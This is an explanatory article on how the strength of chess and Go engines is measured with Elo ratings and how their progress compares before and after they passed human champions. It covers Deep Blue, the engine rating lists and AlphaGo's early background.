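# How fast chess and Go engines improved after they surpassed human champions

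## How engine strength is measured, and what counts as catching up

A chess or Go engine is a program that chooses moves in the game. Chess engines passed the best human players between 1997 and about 2006, and Go engines did so in 2016 and 2017. Both have kept getting stronger since, although no human player could show them better moves. Whether they improved faster or more slowly after that point depends partly on the engines and partly on how strength is measured.

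Catch-up is the period in which engines were weaker than the best humans, so programmers could draw on human games and knowledge. Frontier expansion is everything engines have gained since. One reason to expect slower progress after catch-up is that copying is easier than inventing. Christopher Whittington made this point about engines copying other engines in a 2024 forum thread, Banks's *Progress over the last 18 years*. He said that a weak engine improves quickly while its author can add parts that Stockfish, the strongest open-source chess engine, already has, and that the work gets very difficult once those parts run out. Chess fits this pattern only in part. Programmers took their ideas about good positions from human players, but much of the early machines' strength came from calculating further than any person could, which did not have to be copied from humans.

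The crossing date, from which the best engine counts as stronger than the best human, separates the two periods and depends on the test used. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, puts it at 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. That score of 58 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 57 rating points, but six games are weak evidence. The US chess federation labels any rating from 25 games or fewer "provisional", as the computer scientist Kenneth Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. Regan also lists later matches in which the champion Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with a commercial program in 2002 and lost 4–2 to another version of it in 2006. Someone who wants a clear and repeatable margin will prefer 2006 as the crossing date.

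### The Elo formula

Chess players have measured themselves since the early 1970s with the system of Arpad Elo, which the international federation FIDE adopted. A win counts one point and a draw half a point. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by D points, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a lead of 46 rating points, 10^(−46/400) is 0.767 and E is 1/1.767, or about 0.57. The stronger player therefore scores about 57 points in a hundred games, an edge that would be hard to notice in a short match. For a lead of 400, the power of ten is exactly 0.1 and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For a lead of 665, E is about 0.98, so the weaker player scores about two points in a hundred games. Each further 400 rating points multiplies the ratio between the players' scores by ten, so measuring a very large lead takes a great many games.

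Real results differ from the formula's predictions. The official table in FIDE's rating regulations (2023) gives the favourite an expected score of 92 per cent at a gap of 400 points. In the 836 human games with exactly that gap in ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*, favourites scored only 88.2 per cent. Human ratings also drift, because FIDE updates them a little after each event and new players keep bringing points in. In March 2024 FIDE compressed the lower part of its scale. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) gives a formula for this change, under which a rating of 1500 became 1700 with no change in playing strength.

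### Pools and anchors

A rating has no natural zero. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction, which is why FIDE's regulations call the scale "an arbitrary one". Researchers can set zero at perfect play in a game small enough for a program to play perfectly, but nobody can do that for chess or Go. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) did it for the connection game Hex on small boards.

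A rating is therefore meaningful only within the pool of players that produced it. Three volunteer rating lists matter most for chess engines. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) began its list in the 1980s with dedicated chess computers, and CCRL and CEGT both date from 2005, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. Each group runs its own games under its own time limits. One forum poster estimated that CCRL rates many engines of amateur strength 200 to 250 points higher than CEGT does, and blamed the two lists' different rating software (*which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*). Ratings can differ even between one organisation's lists. De Billoëz (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, noted that one version of Stockfish stood near 3800 on CCRL's fast-game list and near 3600 on its slower one, and concluded that at least one figure had to be wrong. John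 Kominek, who runs large engine experiments as a hobby, replied that neither was wrong. The lists are separate pools, and fast games widen the rating gaps between engines because weaker ones make more mistakes to exploit.

Comparing engine ratings with human ones requires an anchor, meaning games or players common to both scales. SSDF tried hard to find one, and its corrections, which Kominek reproduces, lowered the whole list by 49 and then 23 points in 1985, by smaller amounts over the next three years, by about 70 in 1989, and by another 100 in 2000, when the top had drifted too high against human ratings. Anyone who computes a rate of progress from the published lists has to add those points back. An error in the anchor also moves the crossing date. Banks points out that on one CCRL list, 950 points separate Spike 1.1, which won an amateur engine championship in 2006, from the Stockfish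 of 2024. That is about 53 points a year, and the top of the list rose more slowly because Spike was not the strongest engine of its day. An anchor error of 100 points therefore moves the crossing date by at least roughly two years.

A rating can be far too high if it isn't properly anchored to opponents of known strength. The website of Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine, once showed a rating of about 15,000, roughly three times that of DeepMind's best Go program, because the rating came only from games the engine played against itself (*How strong is leela zero actually?*). DeepMind rated AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, more reliably by putting an outside program with a publicly known rating into the same tournament as AlphaZero's successive versions (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). In *Do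 programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), AI coding agents wrote 34 chess engines. Fifteen came with a home-made rating estimate, and 11 of those estimates were 200 to 1,100 points higher than outside measurement showed. Two of the four good estimates were based on at least 100 games at each of several opponent strengths.

### Why an engine's games against itself flatter it

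Developers test a change by playing the new version against the old one, and the gain usually looks larger than it would against other engines. In the forum thread *Stockfish testing*, Joona Kiiski put the exaggeration at about a factor of two. A plausible reason is that two versions of one program play so similarly that most decisive games are decided by the change, whereas games against other engines are decided by many other differences too. The exaggeration helps developers detect small improvements in fewer games. JoAnn Peeler's rule in *Self testing vs Gauntlets* is to use the old version to find out whether a change helps and a varied set of other engines to find out by how much.

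Kominek's results show how wrong engine ratings can be when different versions stop playing one another. He had several versions of Stockfish play one another at small budgets of positions per move, then raised the budgets and had each version play only itself. The ratings of versions 10 and 11 rose past 4000 with no sign of levelling off, while those of versions 12 to 15.1, which use a small neural network to judge positions, levelled off around 3600. This ordering is backwards, since version 15.1 would easily beat version 10 on equal terms.

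Before engines had surpassed the human champions, Hans Berliner and colleagues, who built the chess machine HiTech, ran long self-play experiments. They wrote in 1990 that projections of gains in strength had "time and again been found to over-estimate the actual gain" (quoted by Regan).

All of this also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* identifies this assumption as the system's central limitation. The assumption can fail when an engine has even one exploitable weakness.

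### Draws and the ceiling

Chess strength is also harder to measure at the top because stronger players draw more often. Almost everyone who studies the game believes that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. In Milvang's data, players drew 22 per cent of games when their ratings averaged 1800 and 40 per cent when they averaged 2400. Draws are far more common in top-level checkers, where two leading programs drew 620 of 624 games in a 2004 match, according to a post in *Elo points gain from doubling time*.

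Draws compress ratings because the formula depends only on the average score. H. G. Muller, in the same thread, compared two matches. In the first, the stronger engine wins 9.9 per cent of games, loses 0.1 per cent and draws the rest. In the second, it wins 10.9 per cent, loses 1.1 per cent and draws the rest. Both matches give a score of about 55 per cent and a rating gap of about 35 points, although the weaker engine wins eleven times as often in the second.

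Regan used the rating formula to argue that engine ratings have a ceiling. Suppose today's best engine, rated R and choosing its moves with a little randomness, could score a fraction s against any opponent. Then no opponent could earn a rating above R + x from those games, where x is the rating gap at which the formula predicts a score of s for the weaker side. In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), Regan took s to be 10 to 15 per cent and R to be 3226, Stockfish's rating at the time in a leading engine championship. FIDE's table converts those scores to gaps of 366 and 296 points, which would put the ceiling between about 3520 and 3590.

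The weak point in the argument is s, which Regan postulated and did not measure. A commenter, Peter Gerdes, objected that an ideal player would choose, among the moves that keep the draw, those most likely to make its particular opponent go wrong, and so might win far more often than a merely correct player. Regan answered that his claim already covers any strategy, and that a program scoring over 90 per cent against the randomised engine would refute it. Others have guessed at a higher ceiling, including a poster in Banks's thread who thought a player would become unbeatable near 4200. The ceiling's actual level is unknown, and the figures come from different rating pools. It is easier to believe that some ceiling exists. Peter Berger, in the thread that De Billoëz began, reported that whenever he set the newest engines against Crafty, a far older program, at slow time limits from the normal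 starting position, Crafty drew at least one game in about ten.

Ratings can rise much further in Go than in chess because games last over a hundred moves for each player, draws are practically absent, and a tiny difference separates winning from losing. Regan noted in 2017 that DeepMind's best Go program was rated more than 1,500 points above the best humans on the scale used for Go, while AlphaZero's chess rating was less than 700 points above them. The larger gap in Go doesn't show that the chess program was a smaller achievement.

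### How an engine chooses a move

Nearly every engine combines search with evaluation. Search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies. It can't continue indefinitely, because a chess position typically offers 30 to 40 legal moves and the possibilities multiply at every step. The evaluation function gives a number to each position where the search stops. In a classical chess engine, this number starts from the value of the pieces, with a pawn worth 100 units, a knight or bishop 300 to 350, a rook around 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000, and is then adjusted for factors such as king safety. The engine works back from these numbers to a move, selecting the best option for whichever side is to play at each step.

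Alpha-beta search gets the same answer as a full search while skipping most of the work. Suppose the engine has found that move A leaves it with a score of 3 against the best reply. It then tries move B, and the first reply it examines leaves it with only 2. The opponent can always choose that reply, so B is worth 2 at most, and the engine drops it without looking at the other replies. If the engine guesses well which moves to try first, the number of final positions it must examine falls to roughly the square root. With 35 moves available each turn and a search ten turns deep, that is around 50 million positions instead of some 2,800 trillion. Modern engines also look less deeply at moves that seem unpromising. They may miss something that way, but Regan estimates that each extra turn of depth now takes them less than twice as much work as the previous one.

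Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) suits Go, where good evaluation functions were hard to write by hand. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues on DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, describes a version that uses a neural network with two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each move, and the value output estimates who will win. For every move in the tree, the search stores the policy's probability P, the number of visits so far N, and the average value Q of the positions reached through it. It then repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U, where U is proportional to P/(1 + N). The search therefore tries moves the policy favours early, but U shrinks as a move is visited, so the search keeps returning to it only if the results are good. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates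 the averages along the path. After 1,600 passes, the program plays a move that it has visited often. Earlier Go programs evaluated positions partly by playing them out to the end with quick, rough moves, and the "Monte Carlo" in the name refers to that sampling.

Imitation learning trains a network to predict the moves experts played in their games. It gives a program a strong start and is the most direct form of catching up. Silver and colleagues warned that such data "may impose a ceiling" on a system, since a perfect copy of an expert plays only as well as the expert. But a program that combines the trained network with search can play better than the people it learned from.

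Self-play replaces the expert with the program's own games. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves. In each position MCTS produced a set of move probabilities π that was usually better than the network's own guess p, since the search had looked ahead and the guess had not. At the end of the game there was a result z, either +1 or −1. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

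The first term shrinks as the network's forecast v approaches the actual result, and the second as its guess at the best move approaches the search's choice. The third discourages extreme settings of the network's parameters θ. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. At any level of play, the search generally chooses somewhat better moves than the network alone, so a lack of stronger examples does not stop the method at human strength. It can still stall, for instance when looking ahead no longer turns up better moves than the network's first guess.

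### Four measures of progress

The simplest measure is Elo points gained per calendar year. AI Impacts applied it to the best program on the SSDF rating list from 1984 to 2018 and, assuming a linear trend, found no jump equal to ten years of progress at the usual rate. The largest jump, equal to four years of progress, came in 2008, when SSDF moved some programs to faster computers and a much stronger version of the engine Rybka arrived at about the same time. Elo per year combines gains from software and hardware, and it falls as ratings approach a ceiling.

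Compute-equivalent gain measures software improvement separately from hardware. It is the factor by which an older engine's computing power would have to grow for it to match a newer one. Regan cites a test in which a current engine running on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster. The gain over the decade was therefore more than fiftyfold, or at least 48 per cent a year. The measure fails when no amount of extra computing power would let the older engine match the newer one.

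A third approach measures progress relative to the research that went into it. Returns to research, r, is the long-run percentage gain in software efficiency from a one per cent rise in research input. Progress can hold steady just because more people are working on it, and r accounts for that.

Strength can also be measured by odds, the head start a human needs to compete with an engine, such as the engine playing without a piece in chess or the human getting extra stones in Go. Odds allow humans and engines to be compared after level games have become too one-sided to be useful. In chess, they also move play away from drawn positions, which hide differences between strong players. But the results depend on how the engine plays against weaker opponents. A developer of the chess engine Komodo estimated in *Elo points gain from doubling time* that telling an engine its opponent's strength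 could be worth 100 points or more when the gap is several hundred.

A hypothetical engine shows how these measures can give different results. Its software doubles in efficiency every year, so each new version plays as well as the last one did with twice the thinking time. In the same thread, Kai Laskos used matches of 2,000 to 4,000 games to fit a rule in which doubling the time is worth about 100 × t^(−0.15) Elo points, where t is the number of seconds per move before the doubling. In this example, the engine starts at 1.5 seconds per move, its team doubles every three years, and its results against a grandmaster are made up.

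| Year | Compute-equivalent gain in the year | Elo gain in the year | Programmers | Elo gain per programmer | Head start at which a grandmaster scores half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ×2 | 94 | 10 | 9.4 | one pawn |
| 4 | ×2 | 69 | 20 | 3.5 | two pawns |
| 7 | ×2 | 50 | 40 | 1.3 | a knight |

The pace of improvement is constant when measured by compute-equivalent gain. It falls by almost half when measured in Elo, and to about a seventh of its initial value when measured in Elo per programmer. But efficiency still grows eightfold each time the team doubles, so r, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of the team, is constant at 3. The grandmaster needs roughly one more pawn of handicap every three years.

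## Deep Blue and the chess programs after it

Alan Turing published a chess program in 1951 that could play a full game, but only on paper. The first complete program to run on a computer was Alex Bernstein's, around 1957. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) rates it at about 800, the level of an adult beginner. That figure is weak because it comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it, and another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 around 1950.

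Programs that entered human tournaments have more reliable ratings. Mac Hack VI, by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt, examined about ten positions a second and was rated 1529 at the end of 1968, close to the average for members of the US chess federation. Northwestern University's Chess 4.5, which examined just under 1,500 positions a second on a Control Data supercomputer, had reached 1722 by 1976. In 1981 Cray Blitz became the first program with a master's rating, 2258. HiTech passed 2400 in 1988, and Deep Thought, from another group at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a regular tournament game and later reached 2552, according to Regan.

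The Scottish master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet by beating Chess 4.7 in 1978, but lost 4–0 to Deep Thought in December 1989. Deep Thought could not yet beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who won both their games in October 1989. In 1985, Kasparov had played 32 chess computers at once and won every game.

Ordinary programs were further behind. In the Harvard Cup, a series of events where programs played grandmasters, the programs scored 2½ points out of 16 in 1989 and 12½ out of 36 in 1995. Those scores correspond to rating gaps of about 290 and 110 points, though with so few games either estimate could easily be off by 50 points or more.

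Programmers disagreed about how to close the rest of the gap. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, had versions of it play each other at different search depths and found that each extra ply (one move by one side) added about 200 rating points. A follow-up experiment found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven ply. Berliner's HiTech group concluded in 1990 that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. That same year, Deep Thought's builders projected a rating of 3400 for a machine with a basic search of 14 or 15 ply. Regan notes that the result fell between the two forecasts.

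### Deep Blue

Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, who had worked on Deep Thought, continued their work at IBM. Deep Thought's special chip, which Hsu had designed in about six months, had 36,000 transistors and only generated legal moves. Deep Blue's chip took more than three years and had over a million transistors, because it was a complete chess machine with its own move generator, evaluation function and alpha-beta search.

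Hsu's group treated the chip's speed as secondary. They tried to put every evaluation term from the chess books on the chip, added terms for each known weakness of computers, and left connections for outside circuits in case new weaknesses appeared. The engineers set most of the weights by hand. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin, the top scorer in three Harvard Cups, helped prepare the openings. Deep Blue therefore depended on human chess knowledge for its openings and for judging the positions where its search stopped, though no human could have taught it the search in between.

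Deep Blue had 480 chess chips, 16 in each of the 30 nodes of an IBM supercomputer. *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives the speed of each chip as 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, or about a billion in total, but the machine averaged 200 million. Many chips probably spent time waiting, because alpha-beta search is hard to divide among processors: the result for one move affects how much of the next move needs searching. Hsu thought that a newer chip, searching 30 million positions a second, might allow a desktop computer to beat the world champion. Desktop computers did so a few years later, with ordinary processors.

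In February 1996, Kasparov lost the first game of his match against Deep Blue, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion under regular time limits. He then won three games and drew two to take the match 4–2. IBM heavily upgraded the machine, and it won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997.

Chance alone could easily have produced Deep Blue's 3½–2½ win over Kasparov in 1997. If two players are equally strong and draw half their games, each has about a 39 per cent chance of scoring 3½ or more in six games. A player rated 100 points below the opponent still has about a 10 per cent chance. Over both matches Kasparov scored 6½ out of 12, though the 1996 games were against a weaker version of the machine.

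### Dating the crossing

In its study of the human range, AI Impacts chose 2006 as the year chess engines surpassed the best humans, though it had earlier chosen 1997. In 2006 the engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the SSDF list, above Kasparov's 2851, then the highest rating any human had achieved.

More matches took place in between. Regan used the engine Rybka 3 to rate both sides in each by the quality of their moves.

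| Year | Program | Opponent | Program's score | Rating of program's moves | Rating of opponent's moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 2 of 6 | 2915 | 2610 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 3½ of 6 | 2850 | 2585 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4 of 8 | 3055 | 2885 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Kasparov | 3 of 6 | 2855 | 2750 |
| 2003 | Fritz X3D | Kasparov | 2 of 4 | 2955 | 2475 |
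| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5½ of 6 | 3160 | 2825 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4 of 6 | 2985 | 2740 |

The program's moves rated higher than the human's in every match, including the one that Deep Blue lost. That seems to support an early date for programs surpassing human champions, but the margins of error run from 115 to 395 points, and Regan warns that the method measures similarity to Rybka 3. Because Rybka 3 is itself a chess program, the method may overrate the moves that programs choose.

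The scores are better evidence when pooled. Regan's data also include a short match that Viswanathan Anand won against the program Rebel in 1999, and Deep Junior's score of 4½ out of 9 at a grandmaster tournament in Dortmund in 2000. With those, programs scored 14 out of 29 against elite players from 1999 to 2003, which is indistinguishable from equality in a sample that small. From 2004 to 2006, in two team events at Bilbao and in the Adams and Kramnik matches, they scored 26 out of 36, or 72 per cent. That corresponds to a lead of about 165 rating points, with a margin of perhaps 50 points either way. Hydra was a dedicated chess machine, but most of the other programs ran on commercially available computers. The matches suggest rough equality around 2000 and a clear lead for programs by 2005 or 2006.

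Rating lists don't give a single date for when engines passed Kasparov's record of 2851, because each list has its own anchor. The top engine on the SSDF list passed 2851 in 2006, but without the list's 100-point cut in 2000, Deep Fritz 7 would have passed it in 2002, when it was rated 2759. On CEGT's single-processor list, the best engine of 2007 was rated only 2813, which would put the date in 2008. CCRL rated Rybka 1.2 at 2994 in 2006, but its testers later took 100 points off the whole list because some people thought the ratings looked high. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 forum post, puts Shredder 9 above human level by 2005, although the engine's SSDF rating of 2808 was still below Kasparov's record.

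On balance, 2006 is a better date than 1997 for when chess engines surpassed human champions. Deep Blue was probably close to Kasparov's strength in 1997, but it never played again, and no program on an ordinary computer was clearly better than the best humans for several years afterwards.

### The rating lists from 1984 to 2026

SSDF has the longest series. It tested engines at the pace of serious human tournaments, with two hours for the first 40 moves, as *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) records. The leaders at selected points were:

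| Year | Leader | Computer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 4 MHz dedicated chess computer | 1631 |
| 1989 | Mephisto Portorose | 12 MHz dedicated chess computer | 2027 |
| 1997 | HIARCS 6 | 200 MHz Pentium | 2418 |
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14 | 1.2 GHz Athlon | 2709 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 1.2 GHz Athlon | 2902 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 2.4 GHz, four cores | 3238 |
| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | 2.4 GHz, four cores | 3241 |
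| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3.6 GHz, eight cores | 3573 |
| 2023 (May) | Lc0 0.29.0 | graphics card | 3610 |

The neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) was the first to pass a rating of 3600 on the SSDF list, after only 297 games (*The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05*, 2023). SSDF closed the list at the end of 2023.

The rise was much less even than the totals suggest. SSDF's top rating jumped by 303 points between 2007 and 2008. Katja Grace, quoted by AI Impacts, noticed that the average program on the list gained about 120 points at the same time, when SSDF brought in faster computers, and that other lists showed a smaller jump. Over the next five years, SSDF's top rating rose by only three points, while CEGT's rose by 169 and CCRL's by 118. One likely reason is the testers' choice of programs, since Houdini, which led both of the other lists for several years, never led SSDF's.

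Small samples are another worry. A poster called Milos complained in *In case you missed it* that Komodo 11.01's leading rating of 3406 in 2017 came from 320 games, many of them against very old engines. His complaint was reasonable, but *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) lists the same engine on the same computer at 3397 after 1,394 games, only nine points lower. Stockfish 11 led that list at 3558, with a 95 per cent margin of more than 40 points either way, and a third of its 330 games were against one much weaker engine.

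SSDF's changes of computer matter more for rates of progress. The July 2020 list rated Hiarcs 14 at 3100 on the Athlon on which Rybka had passed Kasparov's rating, and its multi-processor version at 3188 on the four-core machine and 3222 on the eight-core one. If other engines gained as much from the newer machines, about 120 points of the rise from 2006 to 2020 came from hardware.

CCRL and CEGT hold hardware nearly constant by adjusting the time limits to a reference computer, so their gains come mostly from software. They still disagree about how large the gains were. *ELO progression measured by year* compares the best single-processor engine on each list:

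| Period | CCRL gain | CCRL per year | CEGT gain | CEGT per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2015 | 340 | 38 | 416 | 46 |
| 2015–2021 | 245 | 41 | 362 | 60 |
| 2006–2021 | 585 | 39 | 778 | 52 |

Rybka led both the CCRL and CEGT rating lists in 2006, and Stockfish 14 led both in 2021. Progress was nearly steady on CCRL but accelerated on CEGT. The lists differed most in 2020, when Stockfish 12 began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. That year, the top rating rose by 125 points on CEGT and by 38 on CCRL.

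CCRL computes its ratings with a program called BayesElo, and CEGT uses one called Ordo. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, suggested that BayesElo in effect counts every draw twice, as both a win and a loss. If an engine wins 20 games of a 100-game match, loses 5 and draws 75, the ordinary count gives it 57.5 per cent of the points, a lead of about 53 rating points. Counting each draw twice makes the comparison 95 to 80 and reduces the lead to about 30. The reduction grows as engines get stronger and draw more often. If Kaufman is right, CCRL understates recent progress relative to earlier progress. Results alone cannot show which list is correct, though CEGT's method is closer to the formula that human federations use.

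The newest figures come from several separate rating pools. On CCRL's fast-game list of May 2026, Stockfish 17.1 with eight processors ranked first at 3792, plus or minus 10 points (CCRL (2026)). Banks (2026) reports two other lists in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, both for chess with rearranged starting positions. Stockfish 18 was rated 4093 on one, eight points behind the engine Reckless, and 3829 on the other, seven points ahead of Reckless. Stockfish 18's two ratings differ by 264 points because they come from different pools.

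On his website, Stefan Pohl Computer Chess, the tester Stefan Pohl sets Stockfish 19's rating at 3905 and rates other engines relative to it. In late November 2026 the latest development version was 15 points higher. Pohl calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks no realistic human ratings exist for engines this strong. His ratings can show which engine leads and by how much, but combining them with the older series would give a meaningless rate of progress. The least flawed comparison uses CCRL's slower games, where Stockfish is now rated about 3600 and the leaders of 2021 were rated 3506 with one processor and 3550 with four, a rise of roughly 10 to 20 points a year.

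### Results in place of advice

Deep Blue's builders could ask a grandmaster whether a term in the evaluation function made sense. Once engines played better than any grandmaster, that became less useful, and programmers relied on game results instead.

They could do this because an evaluation can be turned into a forecast. Regan took games between human players of similar strength, had Stockfish evaluate the positions, and compared each evaluation v with the share of points that the players went on to score. The relationship fitted a simple curve,

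p = A + (1 − 2A) / (1 + e^(−Bv)),

where A is the small chance of spoiling a completely won game and B measures how sharply a difference in evaluation affects the result. B is about 60 per cent larger for players rated in the 2600s than for those in the 1600s, so a given advantage is worth more in stronger hands.

In automated tuning, a programmer collects many positions from finished games, converts the engine's evaluation of each into a forecast of the result, and has a computer adjust the evaluation's weights to make the forecasts as accurate as possible. Suppose an engine values a certain kind of advanced pawn at 50 units and forecasts an average score of 57 per cent for the side with the pawn, but that side actually scored 62 per cent. The tuning will tend to raise the pawn's value, and nobody needs to know why the pawn is worth more.

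Amir Ban, a co-developer of the chess program Junior, argued in 2012 that the evaluation function with the best forecasts also plays best. Regan notes a gap in this argument, because rescaling all of an engine's evaluations changes its forecasts but not its moves. Play depends on how the engine ranks positions, so better forecasts are a promising sign, but programmers still have to test the engine in games.

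Developers test a change by playing the new version against the old one, and small improvements take many games to detect. A change worth three rating points raises the expected score by only 0.43 percentage points. If half the games end in draws, it takes about 27,000 games for that gain to equal two standard errors. With games lasting a minute, this takes one processor about 19 days. At SSDF's tournament pace, with 40-move games lasting up to four hours, it would take about 12 years. So developers test mostly with very fast games, and Stockfish's developers spread theirs over volunteers' computers.

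Such tests are especially useful for shortcuts in the search, where human intuition is a poor guide. Regan credits much of the software gain to two such shortcuts. Late move reductions search unpromising moves less deeply. Null-move pruning lets the opponent move twice in a row, and if that doesn't rescue the opponent's position, the engine assumes the line is winning and searches it less deeply. This test gives the wrong answer in some endgames where having to move is a disadvantage. With these shortcuts, each extra ply takes less than twice as much computation as the one before, instead of about six times as much. Programmers need test games to find out whether the extra depth makes up for the mistakes.

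People still had to think of the shortcuts and the terms, but the way those ideas were judged changed. The available evidence doesn't show how much of the later gain came from better testing and how much from new ideas. In *Computer chess progress over the last 20 years!*, a forum poster, fierz, asked that question and made a useful attempt to measure the total gain.

### Rates before and after the crossing

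In AI Impacts' figures, chess engine ratings rose from 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, about 43 points a year, and then to 3558 in July 2020, about 47 points a year. The 1957 rating is too uncertain to show that engines improved faster after they surpassed human champions. AI Impacts found estimates of 800 to 1200 for programs of the 1950s and 1960s, and starting from 1200 gives 35 points a year before 2006. Starting from Mac Hack's tournament rating of 1529 in 1968 gives 36. Faster computers may have added 120 points after 2006, and subtracting them reduces the later rate from 47 points a year to about 38.

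If machines surpassed human champions in 1997 and Deep Blue's true strength was 2850, as the quality of its moves suggests, the best machines gained 51 rating points a year before 1997 and 31 a year from then to 2020. The gains slowed partly because IBM retired Deep Blue, nobody replaced it with a much larger machine, and developers spent the next several years bringing ordinary computers up to its level.

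In SSDF's own series, progress appears to slow from about 60 points a year to between 42 and 46, whichever date is used. But the early rate was measured on home computers that were catching up with much larger machines. In 1989 SSDF's top-rated computer was at 2027, while Deep Thought was already above 2500. The downward corrections of the 1980s may also have lowered the early rate, by up to about ten points a year, if the 1984 figure does not include them. The cut made in 2000 doesn't distort the comparison, because the 1997 figure already includes it.

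fierz tried to remove hardware altogether by putting every year's best engine on CCRL's scale. For 2006 to 2015 CCRL's own list was enough. For earlier years fierz took SSDF ratings, corrected them for slower computers by comparing engines that SSDF had tested on two machines, and joined the lists through Rybka 1.2, which was on both. The result runs from 2524 in 1997 through 2899 in 2006 to 3267 in 2015, or 42 points a year before 2006 and 41 after.

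Other posters objected to linking whole lists through one or two engines, and their objections would change the estimated rate in opposite directions. Joost Buijs thought the correction for hardware, about 119 points for a more than sixfold difference in speed, was far too small. At the customary 70 points per doubling of speed, it would be about 180, and the rate before 2006 would fall to 35 points a year. But a CCRL tester reported that a whole group of engines stood about 100 points lower on CCRL than on SSDF, whereas Rybka differed by only seven. Joining the lists through that group raises the earlier rate to 52. Buijs guessed that software progress was at most 450 points over the 18 years, or 25 a year, but he offered no measurements.

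| Series | Crossing date | Elo per year before | Elo per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best machine of any kind, with Deep Blue at 2850 | 1997 | 51 (from 1957) | 31 (to 2020) |
| SSDF leader | 1997 | 61 (from 1984) | 46 (to 2023) |
| Bernstein's program, Rybka 1.2, Stockfish 11 | 2006 | 43 (from 1957) | 47 (to 2020) |
| SSDF leader | 2006 | 58 (from 1984) | 42 (to 2023) |
| Software only, linked through Rybka 1.2 | 2006 | 42 (from 1997) | 41 (to 2015) |
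| CCRL, one processor | 2006 | no data | 39 (to 2021) |
| CEGT, one processor | 2006 | no data | 52 (to 2021) |

The software-only series is the fairest comparison because it uses one scale and one level of hardware throughout, but its earlier rate could be anywhere from 35 to 52 points a year. If we date the point when machines surpassed human champions to 2006, chess software gained about 40 points a year both before and after, though a change of ten points a year in either direction would be too small to detect in these lists. If we date it to 1997, the best machines gained about 50 points a year before and 30 after.

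## AlphaGo: from human games to self-play

Go programs passed the best human players about ten years after chess programs did, and much more suddenly. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the player who surrounds more territory wins. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Looking ahead therefore takes far more computation in Go. Evaluating a position is also harder, because a chess programmer can start from the value of the pieces, while Go stones are identical and a stone's value depends on the stones around it.

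### The slow catch-up

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 as part of his thesis. Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. The evidence for those years is mostly informed guesswork, because programs rarely played in human tournaments.

Handicap games give better evidence of later programs' strength. Amateur ranks rise from about 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. One amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before play starts. The number of stones a program needs for an even game therefore measures how far it is behind its opponent.

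In the 1990s Go programs were far weaker than strong human players. The Ing Foundation offered over a million US dollars for a program that could beat young trainee professionals without a handicap, and smaller prizes for wins with one. The foundation ended its sponsorship after 2001, by which time programs had won only the prizes for handicaps of 11 stones or more, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*.

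Even those results overstated the programs' strength. In 1995 the program HandTalk beat two of three trainees who gave it 13 stones and had played it only once before. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur about ten ranks weaker than the trainees, gave it 20 stones and won. He had learned its weaknesses over many games, though he may also have faced a weaker commercial version. Nick Wedd describes both events in his list of public matches between people and Go programs on computer-go.info.

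In computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, Wedd notes that extra processing power made little difference to Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, while chess programs used it to search deeper. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which arrived in 2006, let Go programs benefit from faster computers because it didn't need a good handwritten evaluation function and was easy to split among many processors.

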